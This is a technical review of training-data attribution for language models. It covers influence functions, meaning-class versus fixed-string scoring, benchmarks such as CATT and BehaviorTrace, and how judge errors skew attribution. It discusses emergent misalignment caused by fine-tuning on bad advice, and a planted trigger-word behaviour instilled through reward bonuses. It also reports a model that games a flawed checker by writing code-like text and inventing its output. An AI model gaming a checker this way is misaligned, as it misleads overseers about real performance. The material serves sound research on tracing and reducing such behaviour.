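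They carried out step 4 in two ways. One used EK-FAC to approximate the inverse Hessian. The other left out the Hessian and took the cosine similarity between the query gradient and each training gradient at the end of training. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the training gradient, which can change the ranking. For example, if the query gradient has length 1, a document whose gradient has length 10 and a cosine of 0.1 with the query has a dot product of 1.0, and a document whose gradient has length 2 and a cosine of 0.4 has a dot product of 0.8. The first document ranks higher by dot product, but the second ranks higher by cosine similarity. In these experiments EK-FAC did only slightly better than cosine similarity, which is much faster to compute.

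### What removing the examples did

For the career advice, removing a fifth of the training data (1,180 examples) had these effects:

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | barely changed |
| 20% most influential | about 40% |
| 20% least influential | almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| 20% least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

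With 440 completions from each of twelve models, sampling noise is at most about 0.7 percentage points, though variation between training runs adds to that. The five-point drop is therefore probably real, but small. Removing the examples that contributed least had about twice the effect of removing those that contributed most.

The results hardly changed when some of the remaining examples were repeated so that every model trained for the same number of steps. An example's length and its training loss predicted little. The results for the other two datasets were similar.

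WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful questions and answers, labels every bad-advice example unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by its underlying probabilities. For a fairer test, they also trained a model on half good and half bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, against 0.9171 for EK-FAC. But removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest led to slightly lower misalignment rates than removing those that WildGuard ranked highest, even though it removed fewer bad examples. Some bad advice evidently contributes more to misalignment than the rest, and a classifier that only recognises bad advice misses part of that difference.

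One of the most influential career examples tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses, post on social media at random and hope for the best. One of the least influential refers a software engineer with 14 years' experience to a free beginners' course, which is poor advice but nearly harmless. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, overconfidence and similar qualities. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence.

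Training on small subsets gave larger differences. Models trained on only 5 per cent of the data had misalignment rates from 20 to 60 per cent, depending on the examples. Paulo and colleagues also sorted the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained a separate model on each. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential group raised the rate by about 20 points, and the least influential group lowered it by about 20. The rate tended to fall with influence across the whole ranking, though not at every step. Part of the effect came from how well the model learned the narrow task, since training on the least influential fifth also cut bad advice on the original topic from about 95 per cent to just under 80.

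These results support ranking examples by influence score much more than they support the additive prediction behind the ranking. Removing all the data gives back the original model, which gives aligned answers more than 95 per cent of the time. Adding up the effects of removing five random fifths would predict almost no change, because removing one fifth barely changes the misalignment rate. Training on a random 5 per cent of the data produced a slightly higher misalignment rate than training on the full dataset. In such a case, influence scores can order the examples correctly without predicting how much a large removal will change the misalignment rate.

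### Transfer between models

Paulo and colleagues repeated the work on models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families. All of them became misaligned, but the examples that mattered most differed between models. On the car advice, the rank correlation between two models' rankings of the examples was between 0.3 and 0.6 for most pairs. On the career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Two training runs of the same model with different random seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so randomness in training explains only part of the difference between models.

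Retraining confirmed this. Removing examples from OLMo's training data according to another model's scores still worked to some extent, but usually less well than using OLMo's own scores. Scores from a model in the same family were not clearly better. Within Qwen 2.5, scores from the 14-billion-parameter model had only half the effect on the 7-billion-parameter model that the smaller model's own scores had. Computing influence on a small model to save money is therefore risky, and someone tracing a claim should use the model that generated it.

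### How far the evidence goes

The query gradient came from the same 44 questions that measured the outcome, so the ranking might have been fitted to them. Using only half of the questions for the query gave almost the same results, but the test still included that half. A stronger check was to build the query from one type of question, such as everyday personal advice, and measure misalignment on another, such as the model's views about the world. The rankings still predicted the outcome, and did only slightly better when the two types matched.

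Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why particular examples are influential, that their method can't detect interactions between examples, and that they have no true influence values to compare the scores with. They found a correlation of about 0.9 between the judge's scores and GPT-4.1-mini's, but report no comparison with human ratings. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* also reports that lengthening the evaluation prompts substantially changes how misaligned a model appears, so the measured rate depends on the test.

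Jaburi and colleagues (2025) had already applied the method to wrong medical advice. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) reports that they found removing the highest-ranked examples reduced misalignment about as much as removing those a safety classifier flagged, but that they tested the ranking only by retraining on its top and bottom subsets. In Epifano's own experiments, on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat data, deleting a random quarter of the bad examples changed the misalignment rate from 28.5 to 26.8 per cent, a difference within the noise. Replacing the same examples with correct answers lowered it to 19.5 per cent. Influence scores estimate the effect of changing an example's weight, so they give little information about the effect of correcting its content.

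In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee found that gradient-based filtering did badly. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones and used each method to remove half of the data. The misalignment rate was 18.7 per cent before removal, 13.9 after random removal and 12.2 after removal by EK-FAC, the gradient-based method. Using a language model to judge the content of each training example brought the rate to zero, because it found almost all of the risky advice.

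The conflict with Paulo and colleagues may come partly from the query, since Rosser and Lee describe their EK-FAC scores as influence on a set of target queries and mention no contrast between high- and low-rated samples. The data may also contribute, since risky advice and ordinary chat are easy to tell apart by reading. Reading the documents takes less work than attribution when the harmful ones are obvious, but attribution is more useful when the documents look equally harmful.

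### Replacing the behaviour score with a same-meaning verdict

To attribute a meaning, a researcher would change only the judging step, so that the judge returns 1 or 0 for each answer and the group mean estimates P_C.

With 0 and 1 as the only scores, the average equals the misalignment rate, so the substitution removes a mismatch in the method of Paulo and colleagues. They build their gradient from average scores but report the misalignment rate, the share of answers rated below 3. In the example with six scores of 8 and four of 1, a training example that changes the 8s to 5s lowers the average by 1.8 points but leaves the rate at 40 per cent. Another that changes one 8 to a 1 lowers the average by 0.7 points but raises the rate to 50 per cent. Paulo and colleagues report similar results when they use the average score as the outcome, so the mismatch did little harm there.

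Having fewer questions to sample from also makes the problem harder. Emergent misalignment shows up on many questions, so even half of the 44 questions supplied 220 completions. A claim about one cheese may have only one natural question, and ten answers to it give a much noisier gradient. A researcher would need either many more samples for that question or many paraphrases of it, and the paraphrases would change the measurement to an average over prompts.

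The training data also differ. All 5,900 examples gave bad advice in a question-and-answer format close to that of the test, whereas the documents behind a factual claim may be a handful among millions, in formats unlike an answer. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which EK-FAC, applied to models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, placed documents that support a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. In another study they cite, TrackStar was worse than BM25, a standard keyword search, at finding documents that entail a fact. A document can be influential without stating the fact, so these figures don't prove that the scores were wrong. No experiment has yet shown whether measuring a whole meaning class would change these results.

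One of Rosser and Lee's tests scored answers for telling a distressed user "your feelings are valid", in those words or similar ones, which is close to scoring a meaning class. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the fine-tuning documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Rosser and Lee removed the tenth of the documents that each attribution method ranked highest, but this did not reduce the behaviour for any method, including EK-FAC.

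Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned many such habits before fine-tuning, which only brought them out. They are less sure about this one, which seemed to come at least partly from the fine-tuning. The same thing could happen with a claim a model learned in pretraining, if a researcher ranks only the fine-tuning data. Cosine similarity would still put some documents at the top, because it ignores the size of their effects.

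## How the result differs from attributing one fixed string

The gradient of log P_C is the average of the gradients for the individual strings in C, each weighted by its share of P_C. A document's influence is linear in the query gradient, so its influences combine in the same way:

I_C = Σ_{s ∈ C} [p(s | x)/P_C] · I_s,

where I_C is the document's influence on log P_C and I_s is its influence on log p(s | x). A fixed-string measurement is the special case in which one string has all the weight.

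The identity comes from research on models that translate a question or instruction into a program, where many programs can produce the right result. *From Language to Programs* (2017) gives a program a reward of 1 if it produces the right result and 0 otherwise, and notes that the expected reward equals the total probability of the correct programs. *Learning from Executions for Semantic Parsing* (2021) considers the programs that run at all. The gradient of the log of their total probability weights each program by its share of that total. Both papers use the gradient to train a model. Attribution instead compares it with the gradients of documents the model has already trained on.

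### Two documents and three wordings

In the France example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" have probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10. Suppose the influence formula gives these effects for adding two documents, A and B (invented figures):

| Completion | Share of P_C | Effect of A on its log-probability | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 45% | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| "It's Paris" | 36% | −0.35 | +0.10 |
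| "The capital is Paris" | 18% | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| The meaning (log P_C) | 100% | 0 | +0.10 |

A scores 0.4 on the string "Paris" and 0 on the meaning, while B scores 0.1 on both, so A ranks higher on the string and B ranks higher on the meaning. A adds 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 to the probability of "Paris" but takes 0.07 from "It's Paris" and 0.03 from "The capital is Paris", so it only moves probability between wordings of the same answer. B adds 0.055 to the total probability of the meaning, which has to come from "Lyon" and the other answers.

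A might only teach the model to be terse, like the quiz answers in the caciocavallo example. Someone who scored "Paris" would then conclude that A is the main source of the model's knowledge of the French capital, while someone who scored "It's Paris" would conclude that A works against that knowledge.

Splitting a string's log-probability in two makes the difference explicit:

log p(s | x) = log P_C + log [p(s | x)/P_C].

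The last term depends only on how often the model uses this wording when it expresses the meaning, so a document's score for a string is its score for the meaning plus a score for the wording. For "Paris", A's score of 0.4 comes entirely from the wording, and B's score of 0.1 comes entirely from the meaning. For every document, the wording scores average to zero over the class when weighted by the shares. A researcher can compute the string and meaning scores in one pass over the corpus. A document with a high score for the string and almost none for the meaning is like A.

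The weighted average is accurate only for small changes. If A changed the three log-probabilities by the amounts in the table, P_C would rise from 0.55 to 0.588, because "Paris" gains weight in the average as it becomes more likely. Log P_C would rise by 0.067, still less than B's 0.1. A single document in a large corpus has a far smaller effect, and the error in the weighted average shrinks with the square of the effect. With every figure in the table divided by 100, A would raise log P_C by about 0.000007 and B by 0.001.

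The score of one sampled answer is a noisy estimate of the score of its meaning. If the string is drawn at random from the answers in C, its score equals the class score on average, and the wording score is the noise. In the example, a single draw puts A ahead of B 45 per cent of the time, and the average of ten draws from C still does so about a quarter of the time.

The result also depends on how the phrasings are weighted. If a researcher writes out three paraphrases and averages their scores equally, A gets −0.08 instead of 0, because a phrasing the model almost never uses counts as much as its most common one.

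### When the two rankings agree

Let w be the share of one string s, and I_rest the document's average influence on the other strings in the class, weighted by their shares. Then

I_s − I_C = (1 − w)(I_s − I_rest).

The two results differ little if the string has nearly all of the class's probability, or if the document affects all the wordings alike. With A's effects on the wordings held fixed, A has a larger effect than B on the meaning once "Paris" has more than about 59 per cent of the class's probability.

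Short answers often meet the condition on w. If the prompt asks for one word, a single string may have most of the class probability, and scoring that string takes less compute because it needs no samples and no judge. But even a name can have several common forms, such as "USA" and "U.S. of A." in the work on surface form competition. Asking for one word also changes the attribution question, since the training documents that influence a model's one-word answers may differ from those that influence its answers in ordinary conversation.

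For long answers, agreement depends on how similar the gradients of different wordings are. Consider a rough model that leaves out the Hessian, in which a class has many equally likely wordings whose gradients have the same length and a pairwise cosine similarity of ρ. The gradient of one string then has a similarity of about √ρ with the gradient of the class, which is 0.9 when ρ is 0.81 but only 0.5 when ρ is 0.25. If the class had a hundred wordings with unrelated gradients, the similarity would be 0.1. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for paraphrases of a single claim. Kim and colleagues found that answer format affected gradients more than subject did, which suggests that ρ could be low when paraphrases differ in format.

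### When the wording is the target

For some questions, the exact string is the right thing to measure. If a publisher wants to know why a model reproduces a paragraph word for word, a class that included paraphrases would bring up documents that only retell the story. The wording score is also the right one for tracing an author's style, or for explaining why a model phrased a particular reply as it did. Explaining why the model made the claim in that reply calls for the class.

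Grammar is another such case. Dai and colleagues compared sentences like "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" with the same sentence ending in "herself". A judge that looks only at meaning might well put both in one class, which would erase the contrast the researchers wanted to study. They trained five models on English Wikipedia and, for each of 15 grammatical patterns, ranked the training sentences by influence on the model's preference for the correct version. They then set aside the sentences that contain the pattern, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5 per cent of the corpus) and retrained.

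Deleting the evidence for a pattern lowered accuracy on held-out sentence pairs more than deleting random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This happened for all 15 patterns in all five models, and the median extra drop was about 12 points. Deleting the sentences most similar in vocabulary to the test pairs also lowered accuracy less. The effect was specific to the pattern, since deleting one pattern's evidence lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that pattern and 0.3 points on another. Attributing exact strings can therefore find data that matter when the behaviour under study concerns form.

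### Fixed-string attribution in 2026

A recent example of fixed-string attribution is *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, from June 2026, whose method goes by the name DABGO. It starts from a sentence that the model generated and works backwards:

1. Copy the trained model twice.
2. Train one copy for ten steps to make the sentence more likely, and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. Scale each update so that parameters important to the original training data move little.
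3. Compute the loss of every training passage under both copies.
4. Rank the passages by the absolute difference between the two losses.

The method relies on the mirrored influence hypothesis (Ko et al., 2024), which holds that a training example's influence on an output is close to the output's influence on the training example. This is plausible because the inverse Hessian in the influence formula is symmetric, so when the measurement is a log-probability, swapping the query and the document leaves the score unchanged. DABGO needs no gradients for individual training passages, but it does need two passes over the corpus.

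According to the DABGO paper, in earlier work, Ko and colleagues traced hand-picked facts with one-word answers, and Isonuma and Titov (2024) ranked whole datasets instead of documents. Their methods only made the output less likely. The DABGO paper reports better results from also making it more likely, and suggests that each direction captures something the other misses. The improvement may also come from taking the difference between two opposite steps, which cancels the second-order error that a single step leaves in.

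The experiments used two small models trained from scratch, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. Each method's score is the percentage change, in either direction, in the probability of the generated sentence after the original model takes one training step on the method's highest-ranked passages. With ten Wikipedia passages, the change was 78 per cent for DABGO, 57 for the keyword search BM25, and about 9 for both TrackStar and random passages. BM25 did better than DABGO when each method supplied only one passage. With twenty passages from the books, where style matters more, the change was 471 per cent for DABGO and 259 for the next best method. Retraining without the chosen passages also raised the loss on the generated text more when DABGO chose them than when the other methods did, but this test covered only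 four texts.

These figures concern the probability of one exact sentence. By this measure, document A would change the probability of "Paris" by 49 per cent and B by 11 per cent, so A would rank higher. Because the measure uses the absolute difference, a passage denying a claim can rank next to one asserting it.

In one of the paper's examples, the model continued the prompt "Ancient Rome." by saying that it was a civilisation "centered on the city of Rome", and DABGO's top passage contains exactly those words. The model may have learned a fact about Rome from that passage, or only the phrase, and a score for the string doesn't show which. In the book experiment, the prompt came from an Edward P. Roe novel and the top passage was a battlefield scene from the same book. The generated text was barely coherent, so there was little to trace except its style, and it was reasonable to attribute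 the exact string.

The four steps don't require a single string. The paper doesn't try it, but a researcher could replace the sentence's loss with the weighted log-probabilities of judged samples. However, the weights are valid only near the original parameters, and ten steps might move the copies too far.

### Log-odds gradients for the training documents

Attributing a class of answers instead of one string changes the query side of the comparison, whereas Yu and colleagues' gains from log-odds came from the gradients of the training documents. Their October 2026 benchmark, CATT, gives a 4-billion-parameter model two tasks. One binds made-up functions to fixed outputs, and the other teaches sorting rules, such as sending luggage with a red strap to the Birch queue.

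A harder version of the function task adds distractors, one-line documents that match the test question's format and end in the same answer but concern a different function. The table shows the fraction of responsible documents each method recovered, averaged over tests with 1 to 50 documents per fact. Grad-Dot is a plain dot product of gradients.

| Task | Method | Ordinary loss | Log-odds | Log-odds, top ten tokens |
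|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Grad-Dot | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions | EK-FAC | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With distractors | Grad-Dot | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| With distractors | EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Sorting rules | Grad-Dot | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Sorting rules | EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Log-odds were enough on their own in the plain function task, but not when there were distractors. Each document's score is an average over its tokens, and the distractors are about 12 tokens long while real documents are roughly 250, so the distractors ranked highest. Summing the token scores instead raised EK-FAC with log-odds from 0.18 to 0.99. Keyword search found at least 96 per cent of the responsible documents in every task, because the invented names and rule attributes appear in both the documents and the questions.

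Yu and colleagues also ran a retraining test on real facts. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on 1.56 million examples from Wikipedia abstracts and picked 50 facts it had learned. For each attribution method, they deleted the 11,522 examples that the method ranked highest and retrained the model. Using log-odds increased the drop in accuracy on the 50 facts from 8 points to 40 for TRAK, from 30 to 44 for EK-FAC, and from 7 to 22 for Grad-Dot.

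Deleting every example annotated as stating one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, so most of the examples that mattered did not state the fact. Deleting the examples ranked highest by log-odds also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind, by 8 to 15 points. Yu and colleagues explain that some top-ranked examples teach the general pattern of an answer, such as how a certain type of question is usually completed. Such an example may raise the probability of the whole class or only of one phrasing, and the benchmark can't show which.

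Every CATT question has a one-token answer, so the string and the meaning are practically the same. The query always used log-odds, so the comparison isolates the change in the document gradients. That change is compatible with a class query because it doesn't alter the query vector, but nobody has tested the combination. The change also departs from the influence formula, which uses the gradient of the training loss. The case for it rests on the retraining results.

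### Written answers and sampled answers

A fixed string often comes from a researcher or a reference list, while a class gradient comes from the model's own answers. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, October 2026) compares the two kinds of target for a planted behaviour. It introduces BehaviorTrace, an open test suite for attribution in reinforcement learning. The items to rank are *rollouts*, the answers that a model samples and learns from during training.

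Nautiyal taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to say the nonsense word "QZXBT" whenever a prompt contains "frobnitz". The model first learned the association through 200 steps of ordinary training on ten examples, then went through 1,000 steps of GRPO. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the rollouts could earn a bonus reward for containing the word. The rollouts that received the bonus are the known cause of the behaviour. Three runs that differed only in random seed ended up saying the word on 100, 40 and 70 per cent of 20 held-out prompts.

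Retraining supports the claim that the bonus caused the behaviour, though Nautiyal ran the retraining in an earlier, slightly different setup where the bonus applied throughout training. Removing the boosted rollouts lowered the rate at which the model said the word by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds, while removing the same number of other rollouts did not change it. On one seed the model still said the word 65 per cent of the time without the boosted rollouts, because the ten warm-up examples had already taught it much of the behaviour.

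Nautiyal then built two query gradients for the word. In one, the researcher writes the word at the start of the reply, while in the other it stays where it occurred in the model's real responses, usually mid-sentence. The table gives the cosine similarity between each target and the gradient of the word's token in sampled answers.

| Seed | Target from real responses | Written continuation |
|---|---|---|
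| 0 | +0.230 | −0.027 |
| 1 | +0.114 | +0.002 |
| 2 | +0.295 | −0.111 |

The 95 per cent intervals for the two targets don't overlap on any seed. On seed 2, the written target points away from the behaviour, so ranking rollouts by it would tend to put the responsible ones at the bottom. A target from real responses matches gradients from real responses, as expected. It is more informative that the written target fails, since it has the same token and only the context differs.

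Scoring the bare string "Paris" may be a mistake if the model usually answers in full sentences. Sampled answers avoid this problem because the claim appears where the model normally puts it.

### What the controls found

The better target didn't make attribution work for whole rollouts. Nautiyal first scored all the rollouts in a training step with that step's single gradient. The methods found the responsible rollouts with a precision of about 0.40, more than four times the chance rate of 0.09. But ranking the steps by gradient size, with no target, gave 0.422, 0.396 and 0.385 on the three seeds and beat the best targeted method on two.

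In GRPO, a group of answers with identical rewards contributes nothing to the update. The bonus creates differences in reward, so steps with bonuses tend to have large gradients. All rollouts in a step share one gradient, so no method could have picked out individual rollouts. Among the early steps, every method did about as well as a random ranking.

Nautiyal next computed a separate gradient for each answer, using fresh samples from a saved model because the training logs didn't keep the text. By then, 82 to 93 per cent of answers contained the word. The model rarely gave answers without it, so containing the word was nearly the same as being a typical answer. Ranking answers by their average token log-probability, a measure of fluency, separated those with the word from those without it at least as well as any gradient method on the same samples. On seed 2, its AUROC was 0.724, compared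 with 0.669 for the centred gradient comparison. Class attribution faces a similar problem when P_C is close to one, because the few answers outside the class are unusual in many ways besides their meaning.

After correcting for fluency, Nautiyal compared gradient direction with gradient size, this time using a target that subtracts a sentence with a neutral word from the same sentence with "QZXBT". Direction scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 on the three seeds, where 0.5 is chance. Size scored 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737. Nautiyal had specified in advance that direction must clearly beat both chance and size, and direction failed this test on all three seeds.

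Sampling new answers from the same model was enough to change whether its score could be distinguished from chance. The seed-1 model scored 0.624 on one set of answers, with a confidence interval of 0.548 to 0.700, and 0.526 on another, with an interval that included chance. The first interval came from resampling a single set of answers, so it couldn't reflect how much a new set would differ. For class attribution, this is a reason to repeat the whole procedure with new answers and, where possible, a newly trained model, instead of relying on an interval from one set.

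Nautiyal suggests scoring only the tokens that express the behaviour, because a long response dilutes their contribution. Li and colleagues saw signs of the same dilution when they averaged the loss over a full response. For a claim, the equivalent would be to score only "Paris" in each sampled sentence. This is harder when the wordings share no token.

An earlier version of the code had a more basic fault because it kept only the first 65,536 parameters of each gradient. These covered the embeddings of about 43 vocabulary entries, which did not include the trigger word. The final version compresses the whole gradient into a vector of the same length, so every parameter contributes.

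BehaviorTrace tests the effect of context, but it can't show whether averaging over different wordings of a claim improves a ranking, because "QZXBT" has a single form and a string search identifies the behaviour perfectly. The evidence comes from a single independent author and covers one small model family, one reinforcement-learning algorithm, one planted token and, for individual rollouts, one gradient method. The gap between the written and sampled targets appeared on all three seeds, but nobody has reported it for an ordinary factual claim.

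## How the judge's mistakes change the attribution

An estimate of P_C counts a sampled answer when the equivalence judge accepts it, and judges sometimes accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Let J(s) be the chance that the judge accepts the completion s. It is 1 or 0 if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same string, and in between if its verdicts vary from run to run. With J(s) in place of the indicator 1{s ∈ C}, the measured quantity becomes

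P_J = Σ_s J(s) p(s | x),

which is the probability that the judge accepts a sampled completion. J(s) doesn't depend on the parameters of the model under study, so the score-function identity still applies:

∇P_J = E[J(s) g(s)].

More samples bring the estimate closer to ∇P_J, not to ∇P_C. The difference between the two gradients depends on which answers the judge gets wrong.

### Mistakes at a constant rate

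Suppose the judge accepts every answer outside C with the same probability a, and rejects every answer inside C with the same probability b. Then J(s) is 1 − b inside the class and a outside it, so

P_J = (1 − b) P_C + a (1 − P_C) = a + (1 − a − b) P_C.

The first term is a constant and has no gradient, which leaves

∇P_J = (1 − a − b) ∇P_C.

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, the factor is 0.85, so every document's score shrinks by 15 per cent and the ranking on one prompt stays the same. The measured probability changes from 0.55 to 0.5175 in the France example, but a researcher who knows the two rates can recover the original value: (0.5175 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.55.

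Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the same relation for models that learn from an unreliable checker. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, identify the factor 1 − a − b as Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. The index is zero for a judge that is no better than chance, and a negative value would reverse the ranking. They used artificially corrupted rewards to train a model to write code, and its accuracy rose when the index was positive and fell when it was negative.

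A small factor makes the ranking noisier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checkers' mistakes. One of the judges it lists, a language model grading maths answers, accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers (a) and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones (b). Its factor, 1 − a − b, is 0.50, so an attribution would need roughly four times as many samples for the same relative precision. False accepts affect rare claims most. When a claim has probability P_C = 0.02, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, 73 per cent of the accepted answers don't make the claim.

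When the attribution is averaged over several prompts, constant error rates preserve the ranking of training examples for the average of P_C, but not for the average of its logarithm. The logarithm weights each prompt by 1/P_C, so a prompt with P_C = 0.02 should get a weight of 50, but the judge's mistakes reduce it to 0.85/0.067, or about 13. Correcting P_J for the error rates before taking the logarithm restores the weight. The error rates may also differ between prompts. Gupta and Joshi report a checker that rejected 49 per cent of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent of those to the easiest. With such a judge, hard prompts would count for about half as much as they should, even in the average of P_C.

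### Mistakes that depend on the wording

The derivation fails if the judge treats wordings of the same answer differently. In the France example, document A only moves probability between wordings of "Paris", and document B makes every wording more likely. The table shows how much their influence on the logarithm of the measured probability can change across four judges, all of which reject every answer that doesn't mean Paris.

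| Judge | Measured probability | Influence of A | Influence of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0.55 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Rejects 36% of Paris answers at random | 0.35 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Rejects every "It's Paris" | 0.35 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Rejects every "The capital is Paris" | 0.45 | +0.07 | +0.10 |

The second and third judges have the same error rate and measure the same probability, but only the third reverses the order of the documents. It rejects "It's Paris", which leaves "Paris" at 0.25 and "The capital is Paris" at 0.10 in the class, so A's influence is (0.25 × 0.40 − 0.10 × 0.30)/0.35 = 0.20. A lowers the probability of the correct answer mostly through "It's Paris", which this judge doesn't count. The order reverses once the judge rejects "It's Paris" more than about 61 per cent of the time.

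In general, with a and b now standing for the judge's average error rates over the model's answers,

∇P_J = (1 − a − b) ∇P_C + P_C · Cov_in(J, g) + (1 − P_C) · Cov_out(J, g).

Cov_in is the covariance between acceptance and the gradient g among answers in C, and Cov_out is the same covariance among the other answers. Cai and colleagues note that a similar term remains when errors depend on an answer's content. A judge that gives each string one fixed verdict makes its mistakes on particular strings, so the covariances are never exactly zero. They are small if the class has very many wordings and the mistakes are spread among them without a pattern.

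Reinforcement learning offers a partial guide to how much this matters. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a checker's errors random if, given whether an answer is right, they don't depend on the question or the answer, and systematic otherwise. They trained models on arithmetic with a checker that made planted mistakes. In one test, rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" drove accuracy nearly to zero, because the model learned to write code-like text and invent the code's output. The overall error rate didn't predict the damage. One error pattern made training collapse, while a symmetric version with a higher error rate only made it level off.

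False accepts do less harm in attribution than in training. The model never learns from the judge's verdicts, so it can't learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, and a false accept on a wording that the model almost never uses adds almost nothing to P_J. False rejects, however, do more harm in attribution. When Egashira and colleagues rejected correct answers in one common format during training, the model learned to avoid that format and then kept improving, so training was only delayed. Attribution takes the gradient of a fixed model, which can't adapt this way, so any document that steers answers towards the accepted format gets credit for the claim, as A does in the table.

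### Biases in real judges

The entailment judge that Hoche and colleagues tested comes close to the third row of the table, since it gives low scores to short and long versions of the same correct answer. Simple rules can be just as sensitive to form. *F1*, a common score for word overlap between two texts, gives "Sweden" a perfect 1.00 against the reference "Sweden" but gives "The country is Sweden" only 0.40, according to *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026). Changing only the instruction for how to phrase the answers raised one model's average F1 from 18.7 to 52.9 per cent. With F1 as the judge, a document that taught the model to be brief would seem to be a source of nearly every fact it knows. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, even maths checkers, which use exact rules, accepted from 53.8 to 95.2 per cent of rewritten but mathematically identical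 answers, depending on their settings.

Language-model judges tend to be too lenient, though not always. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols or stock openings that contain no answer 80.6 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6 per cent of the time. These models are old, but newer ones still differ in the direction of their mistakes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 classified answers with almost the same accuracy, 96.7 and 96.5 per cent, but 86 per cent of GLM-5.3's mistakes were too lenient, against 54 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A manual check in *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark of how well assistants remember their users, found a similar split. When one judge was wrong, it usually underestimated the answer (37 of 58 mistakes), while the other usually overestimated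 it (36 of 47).

Leniency would be harmless on a single prompt if it applied equally to all wordings. Evidence on length and extra detail suggests it doesn't, although most of that evidence comes from judges choosing the better of two answers rather than deciding whether two answers match. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded 50 answers with elaboration that added no facts. Three of the five judge models preferred the padded versions, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44, and Claude slightly preferred the originals (−0.12). Judges can keep some of their preference for detail even when the detailed answer is wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on questions about images, and their accuracy fell to just above chance when the more informative answer was wrong half the time.

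Judges can also be less accurate on longer answers without being biased in a fixed direction. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), judges were less accurate on the longest answers than on the shortest in a dataset about correctness, but the pattern differed between datasets. Nobody seems to have measured how equivalence judges treat hedged answers such as "probably Paris".

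*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines failures that occur when a judge should compare an answer with a supplied reference but relies on its own knowledge instead. If the reference makes a false claim, such as that caciocavallo is Canadian, a judge that knows the claim is false may reject answers that match it. It probably rejects a confident full sentence more often than the single word "Canada", because the sentence gives it more to object to.

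### How fine the meaning should be

Some disagreements with a judge aren't mistakes. Whether "Paris" and "Paris, on the Seine" have the same meaning depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.50 and "Paris, on the Seine" with probability 0.20. A travel guide in the training data adds 0.04 to the longer answer, taking 0.03 from the shorter one and 0.01 from wrong answers. (These figures are invented.) The guide's effect is then:

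| Class | Effect of the travel guide |
|---|---|
| Names Paris, with or without detail | +0.01 |
| Names Paris and adds nothing | −0.03 |
| Says that Paris is on the Seine | +0.04 |

Each figure is correct under a different definition of the meaning. A judge makes a mistake only relative to a definition, so the researcher has to choose one before identifying the judge's mistakes. Bidirectional entailment applies the second definition whether or not the researcher intended it.

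Gupta and Joshi make the same point about checkers in reinforcement learning, where the intended label is "already a choice", such as whether to count a correct answer reached through faulty steps. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that theories of meaning are contested. They argue that considering a specific model and use resolves many difficulties, but advise care in comparing very different models and contexts.

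*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) gives an example of a written definition. Its judge counts an answer as correct if it is directly equivalent to the reference, if one contains the other, or if it is vague but right. The definition also allows the judge, sparingly, to overrule the reference using its own world knowledge. That rule is sensible for measuring accuracy, but someone tracing the caciocavallo claim would have to remove it.

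### Soft scores

A judge can return a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, usually the probability it gives to "yes". If a judge says yes to an answer 70 per cent of the time, recording 0.7 gives the same result on average as recording its individual verdicts, with less noise. Applying a fixed threshold gives a different result, because it turns 0.51 into 1 and 0.49 into 0.

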